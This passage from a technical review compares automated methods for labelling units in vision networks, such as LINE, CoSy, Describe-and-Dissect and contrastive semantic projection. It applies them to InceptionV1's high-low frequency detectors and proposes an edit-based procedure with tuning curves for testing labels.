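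Describe-and-Dissect generates labels instead of choosing them from a fixed list. It crops the image regions that most activate a unit, captions each crop and has a language model summarise the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then draws each candidate, and the method ranks the candidates by how strongly their pictures activate the unit. The labels can be too broad, such as "various perched creatures", which *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the cropping. A crop that cuts off the smooth side of a frequency transition would also remove the transition.

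Captions can also omit the relevant property. In an example from Chiaburu and colleagues, a feature's activation was 5 out of 10 for a patch of grass and 6 for a patch of cloudy sky. The captions mention "texture" in both patches and the "serene and peaceful" mood of the sky, but not how fine the detail is or where it changes.

MAIA gives a vision-language model tools to find, generate and edit images, and lets it choose its own experiments. For example, it could mirror an image and check whether a unit still responds. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running MAIA on 100 units from a late layer of ResNet-50 cost about $65. The first attempt produced no description for about ten of them. At that price, running MAIA on the 256 units of mixed3a would cost about $166.

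### How LINE searches for a label

LINE replaces a single guess with a search. It needs a unit's activations but not the network's weights, and works as follows:

1. LINE runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. It puts the five class names with the highest scores on a scoreboard, along with five random ones for variety.
2. A small language model reads the names and scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words. Its instructions include a list of earlier proposals that it must not repeat.
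3. An image generator draws five realistic photographs of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. The unit's average activation on the five pictures becomes the concept's score, which goes on the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts. LINE scores the summary too, then returns the concept with the highest score.

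For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. Later proposals included "iron" (0.23), and the summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The search produced no explanation for why pool tables activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the most promising path, and so can miss the other meanings of a polysemantic unit.

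On average, the language model supplied the winning label for a quarter of the units. The other winning labels were ImageNet class names from the initial scoreboard.

### The CoSy benchmark

CoSy, the benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced, tests a label by turning it into pictures. An image generator draws the label, typically 50 times. The program then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs, averaging each activation map over all positions. If A₀ is the set of activations for the photographs and A₁ the set for the generated pictures, the score is

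AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (|A₀| · |A₁|)

where each pair has one activation a from A₀ and one activation b from A₁. For example, suppose three photographs give 1, 2 and 4, and two generated pictures give 3 and 5. The generated picture wins five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A label with no relation to the unit should score about 0.5.

Kopf and colleagues checked this on output units, whose correct labels are the names of their classes. In four networks, correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, while random labels scored 0.44 to 0.49.

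The table shows the average AUC that Zaigrajew and colleagues measured for 100 units near the end of each network. All the networks except DINOv3 learned from ImageNet.

| Network | LINE | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

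A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the last two networks, which are transformers. LINE's lead over INVERT and CLIP-Dissect may come partly from the word lists those two methods use. When Kopf and colleagues added the dataset's class names to the lists and tested ResNet-50, INVERT scored 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95. MILAN scored 0.44, perhaps because labels such as "similar patterns" are too vague to guide an image generator well.

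LINE and CoSy also used the same image generator, which could favour LINE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its score for ResNet-50 fell only to 0.95, so the shared generator explains little of LINE's lead.

More seriously, AUC doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of cocker spaniels will activate it more than nearly all ordinary photographs do. The label "cocker spaniel" then gets an AUC close to 1, although it leaves out most of what the unit responds to.

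Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test on real photographs. A model similar to CLIP estimated how well the label fitted each photograph, and the team correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. For ResNet-50, LINE's labels averaged a correlation of only 0.08, though this was the best of the four methods. The model's estimates are imperfect, and a narrow label fits few photographs, so even a correct label could score well below 1. Still, an AUC of 0.97 doesn't mean that a label predicts most of a unit's behaviour.

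### Early layers

High-low frequency detectors appear early in a network, where labelling methods do worse. Kopf and colleagues found that scores in ResNet-18 generally fell towards the early layers for all four methods they tested. In tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, LINE was the only method with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer. They caution that LINE may still do worse on some early units than methods whose lists include colour and texture words, because its scoreboard starts with ImageNet classes, which are mostly objects.

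For a high-low frequency detector, the initial scoreboard might contain "hummingbird" and other things that people photograph against blurred backgrounds. The language model receives only the names and scores, not the images, so it has to infer the blur. LINE's instructions include an example that goes from "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" to "polka dots", so the language model can move from objects to a pattern. But blur may be harder to infer than spots, because it comes from the camera and isn't part of what the objects look like.

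Even if the language model proposed "sharp beside blurred", the image generator would still have to draw it. In the weightlifting example, the generator had trouble with abstract concepts such as "weighted axis", and camera angle and lighting often influenced the pictures more than the concept did.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried starting from a random tenth of the class names, which lowered AUC by at most 0.06. The remaining names were still mostly objects, and the test used units near the end of each network, so the starting list may still matter for early layers.

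### The hummingbird problem

The top crops for unit 136, one of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, include the feathers on a hummingbird's head. If a program labels the unit "hummingbird", an image generator given that label will probably draw the bird with sharp feathers in front of a blurred garden, because many photographs of hummingbirds look like that. These pictures could activate the unit strongly and give the label a high AUC, even if the unit responds only to the frequency transition.

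The other fourteen detectors, which prefer different orientations, could also have "hummingbird" as a high-scoring label. The bird's outline runs in every direction, with fine detail on the inside and blur on the outside, so every detector would respond to some part of it. CoSy averages a unit's activation over the whole picture, so the response would count wherever it occurred.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs and measured how far activation fell. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation almost to zero. The same test wouldn't show whether "hummingbird" is the right label, because removing the bird also removes the feathers and the frequency transition, so activation should fall whichever label is right.

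Edits that change one property at a time are more informative. Take a crop the size of the unit's receptive field, with feathers on the left and blur on the right, and record the activation at its centre. A unit that prefers this arrangement could have any of four labels, which predict different responses to three edits:

| Label | Mirror the crop | Sharpen the background | Replace the bird with gravel |
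|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | High | High | Low |
| Object boundary | High | High | High |
| Fine detail on the left | Low | High | High |
| Fine detail on the left, smoothness on the right | Low | Low | High |

No two rows are the same, so the three edits together can separate the labels. The mirror test needs a crop because a whole photograph of a bird contains both polarities, and mirroring it would hardly change the average activation. A unit might also respond only to birds that face one way, just as some units in InceptionV1 respond only to dog heads that face one way. Replacing the bird with gravel would reveal this.

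Editing software can't recover detail that the camera never recorded, so "sharpening" the background means replacing it with something like sharp leaves of similar colour and brightness. The gravel should fill the bird's outline and be about as fine as the feathers. Contrast also has to match on the two sides, to rule out a unit that responds to contrast alone.

Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their image editor sometimes failed to remove an object, changed something else, or returned an image at a different resolution. Resizing can remove fine detail, which would make a frequency-sensitive unit respond less regardless of the edit. The original and edited crops should therefore go through the same resizing, and an edit that changes nothing should serve as a baseline.

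### Contrastive examples

The top images for a unit often share several properties. A contrastive example is an image that resembles a top image but activates the unit weakly. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) paired top images with contrastive examples, both to propose labels and to choose among them. For each top image, they used CLIP to find the most similar image that activated the unit less than average. They then showed both sets to a vision-language model and asked what was present only in the top images. With three labels for each of 200 sparse autoencoder features, this gave 529 different labels, compared with 390 from the top images alone.

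To choose a label, the method represents each image as a vector of length 1 and subtracts what the pair has in common:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

Here φ gives the vector for an image, x⁺ is the top image, x⁻ is its contrastive partner, and γ sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "spider web" and (0, 1) for "spider". A top image with both has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so "spider" seems the better label. A contrastive image with a spider but no web has the vector (0, 1). With γ = 1, the subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), and "spider web" becomes the better label. Bouanani and colleagues found a feature like this, which methods without contrastive examples labeled "spider" or "garden spider".

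On ResNet-50, images generated from the method's labels activated units at 34 percent of their maximum on average, compared with 31 percent for CLIP-Dissect. Adding the labels that the vision-language model proposed from contrastive pairs raised the figures to 41 and 39 percent. The method did less well at predicting activations across real photographs. A method that fits linear models to the whole range of activations did best on that test.

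The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responded to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in similar places. Subtracting them weakened everything related to animals, so the method chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

For a frequency transition, the ideal partner would be a photograph of the same hummingbird against sharp leaves. A vision-language model that compared the two might well mention the blurred background. Polarity would be harder because an image and its mirror image have nearly the same content, so their CLIP vectors are probably very similar. Bouanani and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.96 in a set of skin photographs. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 as long as the original, and it chose worse labels than CLIP-Dissect on those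 photographs. A mirrored pair might leave an even shorter vector.

### Turning descriptions of monkey neurons into images

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to brains in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, where they described in words what macaque visual neurons respond to, using 438 neurons from area V1 and 205 from V4, a later area. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through networks trained to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, a language model read detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It did the same for the lowest 15 if the neuron was active enough for images to suppress it.

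The descriptions of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture, as in a glossy, eye-like form. The descriptions of V1 neurons were mostly about oriented edges, spatial frequency and whether a feature was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The team hadn't told the language model what V1 neurons are known to respond to, so it is at least possible to identify spatial frequency as a relevant property in words.

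An image generator then made pictures from each description. A search program rotated, resized and moved the pictures to get the most extreme predicted response. The table shows how many neurons passed the test and the results for random photographs put through the same search.

| Area and target | From descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
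| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The random photographs show that the search alone can't explain the results. But rotating a picture changes its orientation and resizing it changes its spatial frequency, so the search could supply values that the description left out or got wrong. With a wide enough range of rotations and sizes, pictures of "fine diagonal stripes" could pass the test for a neuron that prefers vertical stripes twice as wide. Running the same search for each neuron on pictures made for a different neuron would show how much the particular words matter. For a frequency transition, the rotations would also have to be too small to reverse the polarity.

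Lad and colleagues tested the generated pictures only on the predictive models, whereas the mouse study showed its generated images to the animals. Lad and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs, or images much like them, shaped every stage of their method. If photographers usually blur the background behind a certain kind of object, the captions, the generated pictures and the predictive model could all reflect that habit. The random photographs would reflect it too, so they don't show whether a description would hold for other kinds of image.

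### Words and tuning curves

The weaker results for suppression in V1 may partly reflect the difficulty of describing visual patterns in words. Lad and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: descriptions seldom give exact orientations and frequencies, image generators may not draw them accurately, or everyday language isn't precise enough. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. They also suggest that many different images may suppress the same neuron, so one description may not cover them all.

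High-low frequency detectors have the same problem. Fifteen units are spread over 360 degrees, but words such as "left" and "upper left" name only eight directions, so some units would have to share a label. "Fine" is also vague. It could describe stripes at both 28 and 56 cycles per image, although a unit that responds to one may not respond to the other.

A tuning curve can give these values. If θ is the direction of the fine side and q is the ratio between the two frequencies, a simple numerical label would be

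r(θ, q) ≈ A · g(θ − θ₀) · h(q)

where A is the maximum response, θ₀ is the preferred direction, and g and h are curves with a peak of 1. Suppose g falls to 0.5 at 60 degrees from the preferred direction, and h is 0.5 when the fine side has twice the frequency of the coarse side. A transition with both properties should then give a quarter of the maximum response. "Fine on the left, smooth on the right" makes no such prediction. The formula assumes that direction and ratio act independently, which the two-dimensional tuning curves of Schubert and colleagues could check.

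A tuning curve covers only the properties that someone chose to vary. A curve for direction and frequency wouldn't reveal the slight preference for green and magenta that appears in the detectors' feature visualizations. Choosing what to measure also requires a verbal idea of what the unit responds to, and a unit for dogs' heads has no obvious property to vary. The best label for frequency transitions is therefore probably a short description with a tuning curve.

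### A procedure for labelling frequency transitions

The table combines these tests into one procedure. The last column gives published uses of the same step or a close relative of it.

| Step | Published use |
|---|---|
| Collect images at several levels of activation | Olah and colleagues, for curve detectors |
| Propose rival labels from top images and similar weak ones | Bouanani and colleagues |
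| Draw each label and compare it with random or wrong labels | Kopf and colleagues; Lad and colleagues used random photographs |
| Reverse the polarity | Schubert and colleagues, by rotating artificial patterns |
| Change how fine one side is, with contrast matched | Schubert and colleagues varied the frequency ratio in artificial patterns |
| Replace the texture but keep the arrangement | Ding and colleagues, with images made for mouse neurons |
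| Edit real photographs | Zaigrajew and colleagues, by removing objects |
| Measure a tuning curve | Schubert and colleagues |
| Predict activations on new photographs | Zaigrajew and colleagues and Bouanani and colleagues, from verbal labels |

Researchers should write down each label's predictions before they make the edits. Otherwise they can easily explain an unexpected result by adjusting the label, for instance from "hummingbird" to "hummingbird facing left". They should also keep some photographs out of the first two steps, so that the final test uses images that did not influence the labels.

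The procedure also needs a comparison group. Each of the three edits leaves a unit's response either high or low, so there are only eight possible patterns, and an unrelated unit could show the expected one by chance. Running the same edits on the other 241 units in mixed3a, starting from each unit's own top crops, would show how often that happens.
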